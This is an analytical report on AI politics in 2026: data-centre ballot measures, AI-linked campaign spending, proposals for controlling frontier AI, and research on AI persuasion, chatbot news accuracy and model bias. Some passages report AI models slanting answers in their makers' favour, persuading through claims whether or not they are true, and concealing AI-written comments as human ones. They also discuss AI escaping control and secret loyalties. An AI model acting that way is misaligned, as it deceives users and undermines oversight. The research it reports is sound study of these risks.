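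Reports of their spending range from $4.1 million to $4.8 million. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, a summary of a TechCrunch article, gives the same total as Miller and colleagues but divides it between different committees.

| Source | Sum | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| NDTV Profit (Bloomberg) | More than $4.1 million | Spending by Leading the Future's network |
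| Newsweek | $4.5 million | "AI money" that Graham received, with no committees named |
| Miller and colleagues | $4.8 million | Two arms of Building the Future, a newer super PAC |
| UA.News | $4.8 million | American Mission and Building the Future together |

Newsweek's description can't be quite right if the money came from super PACs, which aren't allowed to give money to candidates. Bloomberg's lower figure might leave out some of Building the Future's spending.

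Carson, of Public First, said Graham's defeat proved that "being pro-data center can't help you". It doesn't prove that, because the committees sent her money when she was already in trouble. Late campaign money tends to go to candidates who are likely to lose, so their defeats don't show that the money failed to help.

Hyde-Smith also lost Mississippi, even though Trump had won it by nearly 23 points. *Mississippi elects Democrat Scott Colom as state's first Black US senator* (Associated Press, in The Korea Times, 2026) attributes the result to the state's large Black population, unhappiness with the economy and Hyde-Smith's mistakes, such as seeming to brush off high beef prices. If a Republican could lose Mississippi for those reasons, Graham could have lost South Carolina even if data centres had not been an issue.

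### Data centres on the ballot

Unlike in races for office, voters in local ballot measures decided directly on data centres. In the complete count for 3 November, the side that wanted limits won 40 of 41 measures. Bonatesta (2026) reports in *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot* that voters approved 27 measures against data centres, including five complete bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. They also rejected 13 measures in favour of data centres. Nine of the 40 were non-binding, so their results did not change any rules.

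Six earlier votes had gone the same way, bringing the year's total to 46 out of 47 by mid-November (McCauley 2026, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*). On 1 December, voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, went the other way and approved up to $55 billion in bonds for a data centre (Platt 2026, *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*). They voted on two separate bond measures, so the total on 3 December was 46 out of 49. Construction had already begun, so Clarksville was not deciding whether to have a data centre.

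The single exception in November was Harwood, North Dakota, where residents voted 325 to 105 against stricter reviews of large projects. Its mayor said the vote was not a verdict on data centres, because the rules would have covered other businesses and cost a small city too much (Greenwood, 2026, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*). Other organisations give slightly different national totals. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) cites a consulting firm that counted 44 restrictive results and one favourable one. The totals probably differ because the organisations disagree about which measures concern data centres.

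Slade, Stockton and colleagues, writing for the advocacy outlet More Perfect Union, calculated that 77% of 265,967 votes on local measures favoured restricting data centres. These votes came from a tiny part of the national electorate, in towns that were voting because somebody there had already objected or a developer had made a proposal. In an October statewide poll in Ohio, which had the most measures, only 55% opposed data centres in their own communities.

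Winning a vote also doesn't guarantee the result people wanted. In Adams County, Ohio, residents trying to stop an Amazon data centre won new zoning powers on 3 November. They then asked the township's trustees for a one-year moratorium, but the trustees took no action, and Amazon's lawyers gave notice that the company would seek to continue under the new rules (WCPO's *Adams County data center moratorium hits trustee roadblock during raucus meeting* (2026)).

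Hollis, Maine, and Mandan, North Dakota, will hold further votes in December. On 12 January, voters in Coweta County, Georgia, will decide whether to stop a $17 billion data centre and ban all others, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Voters force referendum in effort to stop $17B 'Project Sail' data center* (2026).

### What the exit polls asked

Two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit polls thought AI would harm society more than help it, according to Bloomberg. Slade and colleagues report 67% for what appears to be the same question, and say 76% opposed new data centres in their community.

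These results show what voters thought, but not why they voted as they did. Republican candidates won far more votes than the other 24% could have given them, so many opponents of data centres must have voted Republican, as polling before the election had suggested.

A second poll looks more relevant because it asked about people's reasons. Slade and colleagues say that 56% of voters called AI a "crucial or major" factor in their vote. Mother Jones, apparently describing the same poll, reports that the question was about "AI and data centers". Someone angry about an electricity bill could answer yes to that question without having any view on AI. Both sources paraphrase the question instead of printing it, as Bloomberg does with the question in NBC's poll.

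Even with the exact wording, the 56% figure would be hard to interpret without the figures for other issues, because a voter can call more than one issue a major factor. Voters ranked the economy and several other concerns above data centres.

### Did "boosters" lose?

Newsweek argued that members of Congress who were keen on AI were the most likely to lose. Using its scores for every member, it found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by 4 November (87%) were AI boosters. It put the share at 60% among the five defeated Republican senators, but only two of them (40%) had booster scores. The share reaches 60% only if Graham counts as a third booster because of the money spent on her behalf.

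The Newsweek article doesn't give the share of boosters among Republicans who won. If 200 House Republicans ran again and 174 of them were boosters (87%, the same share as among the losers), then 13 of 174 boosters lost and 2 of 26 others did. That is between 7% and 8% of each group, so being a booster would have made no difference. If only 100 of the 200 were boosters, 13% of them lost compared with 2% of the rest, and Newsweek's finding would be important.

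The true share of boosters is probably well above half, given how highly congressional Republicans scored on data centres. If it were 70%, a group of 15 losers would include 13 or more boosters by chance about one time in eight.

The members who lost also mostly held competitive seats, so they should be compared with Republicans who held similar seats and kept them. The national swing was large enough to defeat many of them regardless of their views on AI. Democrats took eight Senate seats from Republicans, according to ABC News' *Democrat Colom flips Mississippi Senate seat* (2026), and Bonatesta reports that, as of two days after the election, they had a net gain of 262 state legislative seats.

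Slade and colleagues make the same mistake from the other direction. They count at least 47 winning congressional candidates who supported a national moratorium on data centres, 17 of whom took seats from Republicans, but they don't count the supporters who lost. At least one politician who campaigned on the subject lost. Karianne Lisonbee, a Utah legislator, made a huge proposed data centre a central issue in her Republican primary against Representative Blake Moore, who declined to oppose the project and won.

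Data centres could still have helped Democrats. If anger about data centres hurt the whole Republican Party, Republicans who were sceptical of them would have lost votes along with those who promoted them, and comparing the two groups would not reveal the effect. A better test would compare the swing in counties where developers had proposed data centres with the swing in similar counties where they had not.

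### Electricity bills or control of AI?

Many people who voted against data centres may have had little interest in who controls advanced AI. Jamil Davis, who canvassed in northern Florida for Black Voters Matter, told Mother Jones that residents kept raising utility bills and data centres. Larry Huynh, a Democratic consultant, told Newsweek that the election was "about costs and corruption", with developers getting tax breaks while voters paid more for electricity.

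The measures fit this account. National Law Review found that they dealt with power demand, building size, tax incentives, the speed of approvals and residents' say in them. None of the types that Bonatesta lists would affect how a company trains or tests a model. A measure in Perry, Ohio, requires developers who seek certain tax breaks to provide financial guarantees, which makes sense only if some residents would accept a data centre on better terms.

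Developers also seem to believe that the burden on local communities is the main problem. Shortly after the election, an industry group published a "Good Actor Pledge", whose seven commitments include paying for power, using less water and creating local jobs (WVXU's *Ohio's midterm elections pushed back on data centers* (2026)). If every company kept the pledge, local opposition might fade without any change in who controls the most capable AI.

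Townspeople who fear AI have few ways to act on that fear other than voting against a data center. Weigel reported in 2025 that Democrats who campaigned on energy costs also found underlying hostility to AI itself. Some candidates spoke about it openly. In his victory speech, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia attacked technology leaders who build bunkers while warning that their own creations could cause human extinction.

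Pollsters could find out which motive is stronger by describing the same data centre to everyone, but telling some people that it would train AI models and others that it would store ordinary business files. They could also tell half of each group that the developer would cover any rise in electricity bills. If that promise removed most of the opposition and the building's purpose hardly mattered, voters were mainly objecting to local costs.

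### Fear of voters and the votes in Congress

The results can frighten politicians even if the cause is unclear. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told Bloomberg that members of Congress would now fear voters on this issue more than they feared pro-AI spending. Some local officials have more reason to be afraid than members of Congress. Voters in Piqua, Ohio, removed city leaders from office over a data centre. Even so, leaders in nearby Union unanimously approved a data centre while residents were collecting signatures to remove them too (WHIO-TV's *Secretary of State responds to possible recall elections over Union data center*).

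Donors still have some influence. Leading the Future says it will spend again in 2028, and a legislator who won easily this time might still fear a few million dollars of attacks in a close primary. But money doesn't guarantee loyalty. The network spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who later supported state AI rules that its funders oppose.

The new Congress will include Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, both of whom wrote major state AI laws and had Public First's help. They and their allies can hold hearings and demand documents with a simple majority, but passing a law takes 60 votes in the Senate. On 11 November Democrats had 55 Senate seats to the Republicans' 44, with Alaska undecided, according to Boston 25 News' *Scott Collom wins US Senate seat in Mississippi* (2026). Democrats would therefore need four or five Republican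 votes. Overriding a veto by Trump takes two-thirds of both chambers, which means 11 or 12 Republicans in the Senate alone.

Leading the Future's spokesman made the same point about the 60 votes after the election. Opponents of new federal rules need only 41 senators to block a bill, so a network that builds ties with many members of Congress can help the industry without changing who wins elections. Supporters of new rules need Republican votes, and several of the Republicans whom Public First backed lost their races.

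## Does public pressure spread control over AI or concentrate it?

Most Americans think big technology companies have too much power, but disagree about who should control AI instead. Rules that respond to public worry can therefore take power from the companies without spreading it more widely. In 2026, much of the power the companies gave up seems to have gone to the White House.

### Who people want in charge

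In December 2025, Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters who should oversee AI. The technology industry came first with 28%, followed by state governments (26%), Congress (24%) and the president (11%). About one in ten wanted no regulation. The reported answers did not include an independent agency, so voters who preferred one had to pick something else.

The industry came first with only 28%, and almost twice as many voters chose Congress or the states. Its lead may still seem odd, given how voters view technology companies. When Fox News asked in June 2026 whether big technology companies or big government was the greater threat to the country, 52% said the companies and 47% the government. In 2019, 35% had said the companies and 58% the government. Some of those who chose the industry may doubt that anyone else understands the technology.

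Two sponsored polls also found that people distrust large companies. In July 2026 YouGov surveyed 1,275 adults for the Little Tech Association, whose largest funders include the start-up investor Y Combinator and the review site Yelp. According to Axios' *Americans say large tech companies have too much power* (2026), 71% said these companies had too much power and 2% said they had too little. In a December 2025 Morning Consult poll for the Tech Oversight Project, 61% of voters said technology companies had too much influence in Washington.

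The director of the Little Tech Association, whose members would gain from curbs on their larger competitors, concluded that Americans want competition, but his own poll only partly supports this. Fewer than one in five people trusted big technology companies to manage AI, but nearly half trusted none of the institutions listed, which included small businesses, Congress and the Trump administration.

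### Safety rules and small companies

Opponents of AI safety rules often warn that the rules protect the companies they are meant to restrain. An audit or an incident-reporting system costs roughly the same whatever a company earns, so it takes a larger share of a small developer's revenue. A small developer may then give up or sell itself to a large one. Some laws avoid this by exempting companies below a revenue threshold, which is $500 million in Illinois's SB 315.

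The figures in this example are invented, apart from the threshold.

| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $20 billion | $200 million |
| Compliance cost without an exemption | $10 million (0.05% of revenue) | $10 million (5% of revenue) |
| Compliance cost with a $500 million exemption | $10 million (0.05% of revenue) | Nothing |

Without the exemption, the rule is 100 times as burdensome for the small developer as for the large one. The exemption delays that burden until the company grows. If its revenue rises from $490 million to $510 million, it owes $10 million, half of the added revenue. Its owners might prefer to sell to the large developer, which already has auditors and a compliance department.

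The best evidence for this concern comes from privacy law. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied the companies that supply websites with advertising and analytics tools. Soon after the European Union's data protection law took effect in May 2018, websites used 15% fewer of these suppliers and the market was 17% more concentrated, with Google and Facebook gaining share. Most of the change had disappeared by the end of 2018, though it lasted in advertising.

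The effect on advanced AI would probably be smaller, because most of the proposed rules apply only to developers that spend enormous sums on computing. If the small developer in the example spends $150 million training a model, compliance adds less than 7% to that cost. The training cost is a much bigger obstacle to new competitors. Large companies also fought SB 1047, which suggests they didn't expect it to protect them.

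A revenue exemption can miss a company that builds a powerful model before it sells anything. Investors valued Safe Superintelligence, a start-up co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, at $32 billion in 2025, when it had no product. California's SB 53 addresses this by placing lighter duties on developers with revenue below $500 million and requiring safety plans only from larger ones.

The wording of a threshold also affects which systems a rule covers. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a House bill covering systems that cost more than $100 million to train, if the operator earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. If revenue is counted separately for each model, the rule would not cover a new model in its first months, even if the world's richest company had made it.

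### Limits on data centres

A limit on new data centres could help companies that already have them. Existing sites would become more valuable, newcomers would struggle to rent computing power, and owners could still increase their capacity by replacing old chips with better ones. A requirement that developers supply their own electricity, like the one Trump signed in December, would also be easier to meet for a company that can finance a power station.

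So far, local limits on data centers are probably too small to concentrate control over AI. The developments that Tom's Hardware counted as delayed amount to about 6% of the capacity that the industry expected to bring online by 2027. The largest AI companies are also trying to build the most, so a ban may hurt them first. The effect of a national moratorium is harder to judge, because it would stop the leading companies from adding sites but also prevent new competitors from building their first.

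Developers could respond to American limits by building data centres abroad, which might give more control to foreign governments, some of them undemocratic. In May 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi, whose rulers do not face competitive elections. This does not show that American voters drove the project away, because the announcement came before most of the local votes against data centres, and the site's attractions included cheap energy and Gulf investors' money. Washington also keeps some control over such sites through its export licences for chips.

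### What the race with China justifies

If the United States is in an AI race, officials can argue that its rival must not learn what American models can do, and that a president must be able to act quickly. The resulting secrecy leaves fewer outsiders who know enough to object. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the federal government ownership of all material that could fuel a nuclear weapon, and made much of the information about such weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it.

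The argument that countries are in a race to develop AI comes more from officials than from voters. In the December 2025 Fox News poll, eight in ten voters preferred careful development, while two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries such as China. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", as Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* reports.

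Some secrecy is reasonable. Publishing a test of how well a model can break into power stations would help people who want to do so. It is harder to justify hiding which models the government tests or how it picks the companies that may use them.

Fear of China can also weaken the executive branch. In the Nvidia scandal of late 2026, it gave members of both parties a reason to question how the Commerce Department had approved chip sales. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the commerce secretary was due before a Senate committee on 17 December. Lau and colleagues describe the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill that would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China, so the department would no longer decide who gets them. Earlier, Trump had used competition with China to argue against regulation, an approach that leaves power with the companies.

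### One national project?

The most centralised response to the race would be a single government-backed effort to build artificial general intelligence. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. A few weeks later Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examined whether merging the Western efforts would be wise.

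Merging Western companies' AI projects into one would end a race that can tempt them to neglect safety. Forethought expects the safety benefit to be modest, because regulation could also slow the race, and because companies sometimes compete to look safer or expose each other's failures. A single project would have fewer systems to secure and more government help, but thieves would also have more reason to attack it.

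Centralizing AI development could help or hurt the United States in its competition with China. Pooling all Western computing power might increase the American lead, which would give the United States time to slow down at a dangerous moment. But China might respond by merging its own projects. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, warned that an American Manhattan Project for AI would provoke hostile countermeasures.

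Forethought is most confident that a single project would concentrate power. Nobody outside it would have the same expertise, so insiders could more easily give AI systems a secret loyalty to one person. No competitor would force it to sell its best systems, and it would work more closely with the president than several companies could.

A careful design might reduce these dangers, for example by limiting the project to training and testing models and letting private companies adapt them and sell access. But competing companies sell access because they need the money, whereas a single project would do so only as long as its rules required it. Forethought doubts that such rules would hold once the project was powerful. It concludes that a merger would probably do more harm than good, but calls this conclusion very uncertain.

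Some readers replied that it had underestimated the danger of having many projects, because each could build an AI that escapes human control. If each project had an independent 5% chance of doing so (an invented figure), the chance that at least one of five would is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The risks are unlikely to be independent, though, since companies copy each other's methods and may share the same mistake. A single project rushing to beat China could also be more dangerous than any one of five well-regulated companies. Other readers expected a merger to slow progress greatly, which would be an advantage to anyone who thinks AI is moving too fast.

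Much of the disagreement depends on which disaster people fear most. Forethought puts the chance of catastrophe from AI that escapes human control below 10%, which is lower than the estimates of many others who study the question. Someone who puts it at 50% might accept a more powerful government to reduce the number of dangerous projects.

Little is known about how the public would choose. The closest evidence is Fox's question about who should oversee AI. Only 11% of respondents picked the president, but overseeing AI is different from building it. Support would probably depend on the project's purpose. Polls on the speed of AI development suggest that a project presented as a way to slow down would be more popular than one presented as a way to win.

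### Public ownership and antitrust

Senator Bernie Sanders put his plan for public ownership of half of the largest AI companies into a bill in June 2026. He estimated that the fund holding the shares would be worth about $7 trillion. The polling company Verasight surveyed 1,690 adults that month, and 69% supported the idea (Stanciuc, 2026, *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*). Support was still 64% when people learned that the proposal came from Sanders, according to *Amerikaner stöttar förslag om att tvinga till sig AI-aktier* on the Swedish business site Realtid.

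A second poll covered only Democratic voters. Jacobin's *Public Ownership of Key Economic Sectors Is Popular* (2026) reports that far more of them supported public ownership and operation of AI than opposed it. The article's writer commissioned the poll, chose the questions, and wants Democrats to campaign on nationalisation.

Public ownership spreads the profits from AI, but it spreads control only if someone other than the president decides how to vote the shares. If a public fund owned half the voting shares in every leading AI company and its managers answered to the White House, the president would control those votes, although few voters want him to oversee AI. Norway's oil fund avoids this problem by generally owning no more than 10% of the voting shares in any listed company, but a stake that small would also give a fund less power to restrain a company.

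Realtid reports another objection, from people who want stricter rules. They argue that a government with shares in AI companies profits when those companies do well, so it has a reason to regulate them leniently. That could apply to small stakes too. Fortune (2026) describes a rival plan, associated with Trump and OpenAI, in which companies would voluntarily donate shares to the federal government. Industry sources guessed at a stake of 1% to 5%, which would give the government a share of the companies' profits but little say in how they were run.

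Antitrust law spreads control by keeping companies separate. In the Little Tech Association's poll, 68% supported using existing antitrust laws against technology companies and 3% opposed it. The remaining 29% took neither side, so many people may not have thought much about the issue.

Antitrust cases are slow. The Justice Department sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, and a judge did not order remedies until September 2025. He barred exclusive deals to distribute Google's products, including its AI app, but let the company keep its Chrome browser, partly because AI had brought new competition to search. Breaking up an AI company could also create the extra competing projects that Forethought's critics fear. Antitrust law may also make it risky for companies to agree to slow AI development.

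### Who may use a dangerous model

If people fear that criminals will misuse a model, the obvious response is to restrict access, but then someone has to decide who gets it. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It expanded the list to about 200 on 2 June, and customers and competitors had no vote on who was included.

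On the same day, Trump signed an executive order that gave the government a part in such choices. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* explains that developers could voluntarily give officials up to 30 days with a model before other partners received it, and that the two would choose those partners together. The order set no criteria for choosing them. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the order covers, based on classified tests.

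The order also states that nothing in it authorises compulsory licensing, according to National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk*. Six weeks later, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that officials were deciding which companies could use the newest models. CNBC relied on two unnamed sources, and a White House official denied that the government approved releases. By October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described the arrangement as "de facto" licensing, and the government had still not published its framework.

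A voluntary system can work like a licence if refusing is risky. AI companies want federal contracts and export permits, and Anthropic had already lost government business after a dispute over how officials could use its products. The case for federal involvement is that Anthropic and OpenAI had been making these choices alone, even though a mistake could expose hospitals and power grids to attack. Officials answer to voters, at least indirectly, but voters can only judge the decisions they know about.

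Public pressure probably had little to do with the June order. Mondaq attributes the order to the abilities of models such as Mythos and to a dispute inside the administration between officials worried about security and others opposed to regulation. An earlier draft reportedly gave the government 90 days with each model, and the two sides compromised on 30.

Public opinion more plausibly influenced the Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force that Trump announced on 4 October, 30 days before the elections. He had promised one in September amid growing concern about AI, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*. In an AP-NORC poll late that month, 67% of adults disapproved of his handling of AI, the Los Angeles Times reported. The task force has 120 days to write a report, and Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) says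 it will consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations.

That fits an attempt to reassure voters, but the summer's hacking incidents may have been reason enough, as with the accord. Even if voters prompted it, they did not choose its form. Trump named Clayton and three other officials to lead it and did not say what powers it would have. One of them, Andrew Ferguson, chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law. He may now have to choose between restraining the largest AI companies and helping them stay ahead of China.

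Congress could replace these informal arrangements with law. Hashim and colleagues describe three bills that would let the government block dangerous models, one of which, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before any advanced model is released. They say this would in effect formalise what the administration already does. A statute could at least set public criteria and let companies challenge a refusal in court. *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, from Tom's Guide, describes a more drastic bill from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, which would ban superintelligence and create a cabinet department that could authorise other advanced models or order them shut down.

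The three bills differ in how much they would rely on the executive. The MONITOR and FRONTIER acts would use independent organisations to test models. The SAFE AI Act, the only one with a Republican sponsor, would put government evaluators inside the companies. It would also let the commerce secretary, whom the president can dismiss, issue emergency orders to halt a model. That power would take effect almost immediately, but most of the act's other measures would not take effect for 18 months.

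## Can AI systems weaken or strengthen public debate?

In experiments, AI systems have out-argued skilled people, but they have also helped people give up false beliefs and agree with opponents. Outside experiments, the clearest harm so far is financial and falls on websites, which get fewer visits when search results include AI summaries of their content. Nobody appears to have shown that an AI system changed the result of an election or a decision about AI policy.

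### Out-arguing the experts

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough comparison of AI and human persuaders. Several of the researchers work for Britain's AI Security Institute. The four experiments had 6,923 participants. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system without knowing which, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political.

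The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They helped choose the issues, were paid to prepare for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Many later returned for coaching that showed them what the AI would have written in their place.

| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
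|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage probably came from how much it could write. It sent an average of 294 words almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Persuaders who made more factual claims changed more minds, whether or not the claims were accurate, and participants could hardly tell when claims were false. A campaign might therefore lose little persuasive power by using an AI system that gets its facts wrong.

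In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years.

A political campaign would struggle to reproduce these conditions. The researchers paid people to take part, but voters can ignore a message from a stranger. Voters also hear from the other side, and many have already chosen a candidate. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments on American campaigns and estimated that contacting voters had no effect, on average, on which candidate they chose in general elections.

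The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. If 1% of an electorate had one such conversation with an AI system, average opinion would move by about 0.13 points at first and 0.02 points ten months later. Repeated conversations might have a larger effect, but the experiments did not test them.

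### How accurate is the news from chatbots?

More people are getting news from chatbots, though few rely on them. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% of people in its international survey used one for news each week, up from 7% in 2025, and that 1% called it their main source. According to Press Gazette, the share has not been rising in Britain or the United States. People most commonly use chatbots for news to ask a follow-up question about a story, so chatbots often explain news that people have already seen elsewhere.

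Estimates of chatbots' accuracy vary widely because researchers count different kinds of error. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that four of six systems answered over 90% of multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC stories correctly. Scores were lower when the questions had no answer options. They were also lower in Hindi, where the systems cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet.

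The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, set a harder test. For its *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed AI assistants' answers to questions about the news. They found a significant problem in 45% of answers, but problems with sources (31%) were more common than major inaccuracies (20%), according to *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*. In the BBC's part of the study, the share of answers with a significant problem fell to 37%, from 51% in an earlier test, according to the EBU and BBC.

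Newer models still make mistakes. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) put 3,135 political questions to four of them. GPT-5.5 made at least one false claim in 8.9% of its answers, and Grok 4.3 did so in 42.9%. Longer answers have more chances to include an error. For example, 3.6% of Grok's claims were false, compared with 4.3% of Claude's, but Grok made more claims per answer, so slightly more of its answers contained an error.

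There are two reasons for some caution about the ranking of models. Most of the researchers work for Forum AI, which builds such tests, and they checked the claims with OpenAI models, which might have favored OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Their automated checker also tended to reject claims that experts accepted, so the true error rates are probably lower than reported.

Chatbots are much less reliable when the person asking is already mistaken. When Suzgun and colleagues added subtle false premises to their questions, models' accuracy fell from between 88% and 96% to between 19% and 70%. Someone who asks why the Senate banned state AI laws in 2025 wrongly assumes that it did, and a chatbot that answers without correcting that premise will reinforce the mistake.

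### What publishers lose

Every chatbot answer about the news depends on someone's reporting, and publishers earn money from that reporting partly through website visits. Agarwal and Sen tested how Google's AI summaries affect those visits. They recruited more than 1,000 people in early 2026 and used a browser extension to remove the summaries for a random group. When a summary appeared, clicks on ordinary search results fell by 39.8%, while clicks on advertisements did not change. People with the summaries did not report a better search experience than people without them.

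News publishers probably lose less than that overall, since not every search produces a summary. Google also restricts summaries for breaking news, according to the Reuters Institute. A newspaper would lose about 12% of its search visits if summaries appeared in 30% of the searches that normally bring it readers.

Well-known layoffs are weaker evidence. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* connects staff cuts at Business Insider to a 55% fall in its search traffic between April 2022 and April 2025. Google didn't introduce its summaries widely until May 2024, so they can't explain the whole decline.

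Chatbots send few readers back to publishers. In *How might the incentives for (news) content to ground AI output*, Nielsen found that 2,576 websites received 4.6 million visits from ChatGPT and about 6 billion from Google over the same period. He estimates that fewer than 2% of major and medium-sized publishers have a licensing deal to make up for this.

Publishers can block AI companies from collecting their articles, and most leading news sites do. But *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) found that publishers lost about 7% of their traffic within six weeks of blocking. Blocking could also change chatbots' answers. Public relations firms are making their clients' material easy for AI systems to find so that it appears in those answers. Nielsen expects such material to crowd out journalism if publishers still have no reason to make their articles available. In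 answers about AI policy, that could mean more company announcements and less reporting that checks them.

### Comments from people who didn't write them

Officials invite public comments to learn what people think, and AI makes it easy to write comments from invented people. But fake comments predate chatbots. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments sent to the Federal Communications Commission in 2017 about internet regulation were fake. Broadband companies had paid for millions of them, and one college student had generated 7.7 million.

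AI removes the repeated wording that used to expose fake comment and letter-writing campaigns. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used an early language model to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's health insurance for poor people. They made up more than half of all comments submitted, and readers he tested could not tell them from human ones. He then told the government and asked it to disregard them. In 2020 Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent about 32,000 emails to American state legislators, some written by students and some by AI. The reply rates for the two groups differed by less than two percentage points.

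In June 2025, the Los Angeles area's air-quality agency narrowly rejected rules to phase out gas heaters after receiving more than 20,000 opposing comments through CiviClick, a company that sells AI-assisted campaigning. The Los Angeles Times later reported that some of the people agency staff contacted denied writing the comments sent in their names. It is unclear whether the comments changed any board member's vote, since gas companies and local businesses also opposed the rules.

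In 2024 and 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments in a Reddit debating forum. Some were written as if by real people, with invented life stories.

No published case appears to involve a rule on AI itself. Using AI to write a letter to an official isn't necessarily deceptive, since someone who writes poor English can use it to express a sincere view. But if officials can't distinguish that letter from an invented one, they may start ignoring both.

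### Can AI companies shape debate about themselves?

A company with a popular chatbot could use it to defend itself or argue against regulation, and users would struggle to notice a slight slant. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested 21 models from seven companies on 206 negative news stories about those companies, comparing how favourably each model discussed its own maker and the other companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI tended to play down their own makers' controversies. Models from Google, Meta and Alibaba showed no clear sign of doing so.

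The researchers measured this bias on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means a model is entirely favourable to its maker and entirely unfavourable to everyone else. xAI's models scored a modest 0.15 on average, but a chatbot repeats the same tendency in millions of conversations.

AI models' bias towards their own developers may depend on the question. *Value Leakage* (2026) asked models for the chance of an AI crash while mentioning a possible investment in a particular company. Claude's answers favoured Anthropic, GPT's were neutral, and Gemini's were slightly unfavourable to Google.

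Neither result shows that a company intended the bias. Models could learn it accidentally, for instance from training texts describing their makers favourably. But companies can also change a model's answers directly. In 2025 an xAI executive acknowledged that someone had changed Grok's instructions to make it ignore sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. He blamed an employee, and the company reversed the change.

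There is little evidence about AI regulation itself. In one of their 25 prompts, Finke and Casper asked whether a story was a reason to regulate the company more. When the story was a claim that DeepSeek had improperly taken OpenAI's data, DeepSeek's model answered no and cited lawsuits against OpenAI over its own use of data. Finke and Casper chose that answer because it was unusually favourable.

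Wilde and colleagues tested AI systems for partisan bias, and most answers passed. Of the failing answers that clearly leaned one way, most from Claude, GPT and Gemini leaned left, and most from Grok leaned right. If AI regulation becomes a partisan issue, such leanings could affect the systems' answers about it, regardless of the companies' own interests.

Researchers could test directly for a slant on regulation by asking every company's models about bills on which the companies disagreed. For example, OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, and Anthropic endorsed SB 53. It would be evidence of a slant if each company's models described those bills in terms closer to that company's lobbying than other companies' models did.

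### Deliberation and AI mediators

Ordinary people can discuss AI policy in depth if they have time and information. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a random sample of people, brief them, let them question experts and talk in small groups, and then survey them again. Members of a citizens' assembly also write recommendations. In 2024 the Belgian government convened 60 randomly chosen people to discuss AI, but their recommendations were not binding. Meta and Stanford University held a deliberative poll on chatbots in 2023 with 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Meta paid for the poll and had an interest in its conclusions.

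The best evidence that deliberation has lasting effects comes from a trial on subjects other than AI. *America in One Room* brought more than 500 American voters together for a weekend in 2019. The share of Republican participants who wanted to make undocumented immigrants leave before applying to return fell from 79% to 40%. About a year later, participants voted differently from a control group. James Fishkin and colleagues (2024) attribute this to greater political engagement, so it doesn't show that the weekend's changes of opinion lasted.

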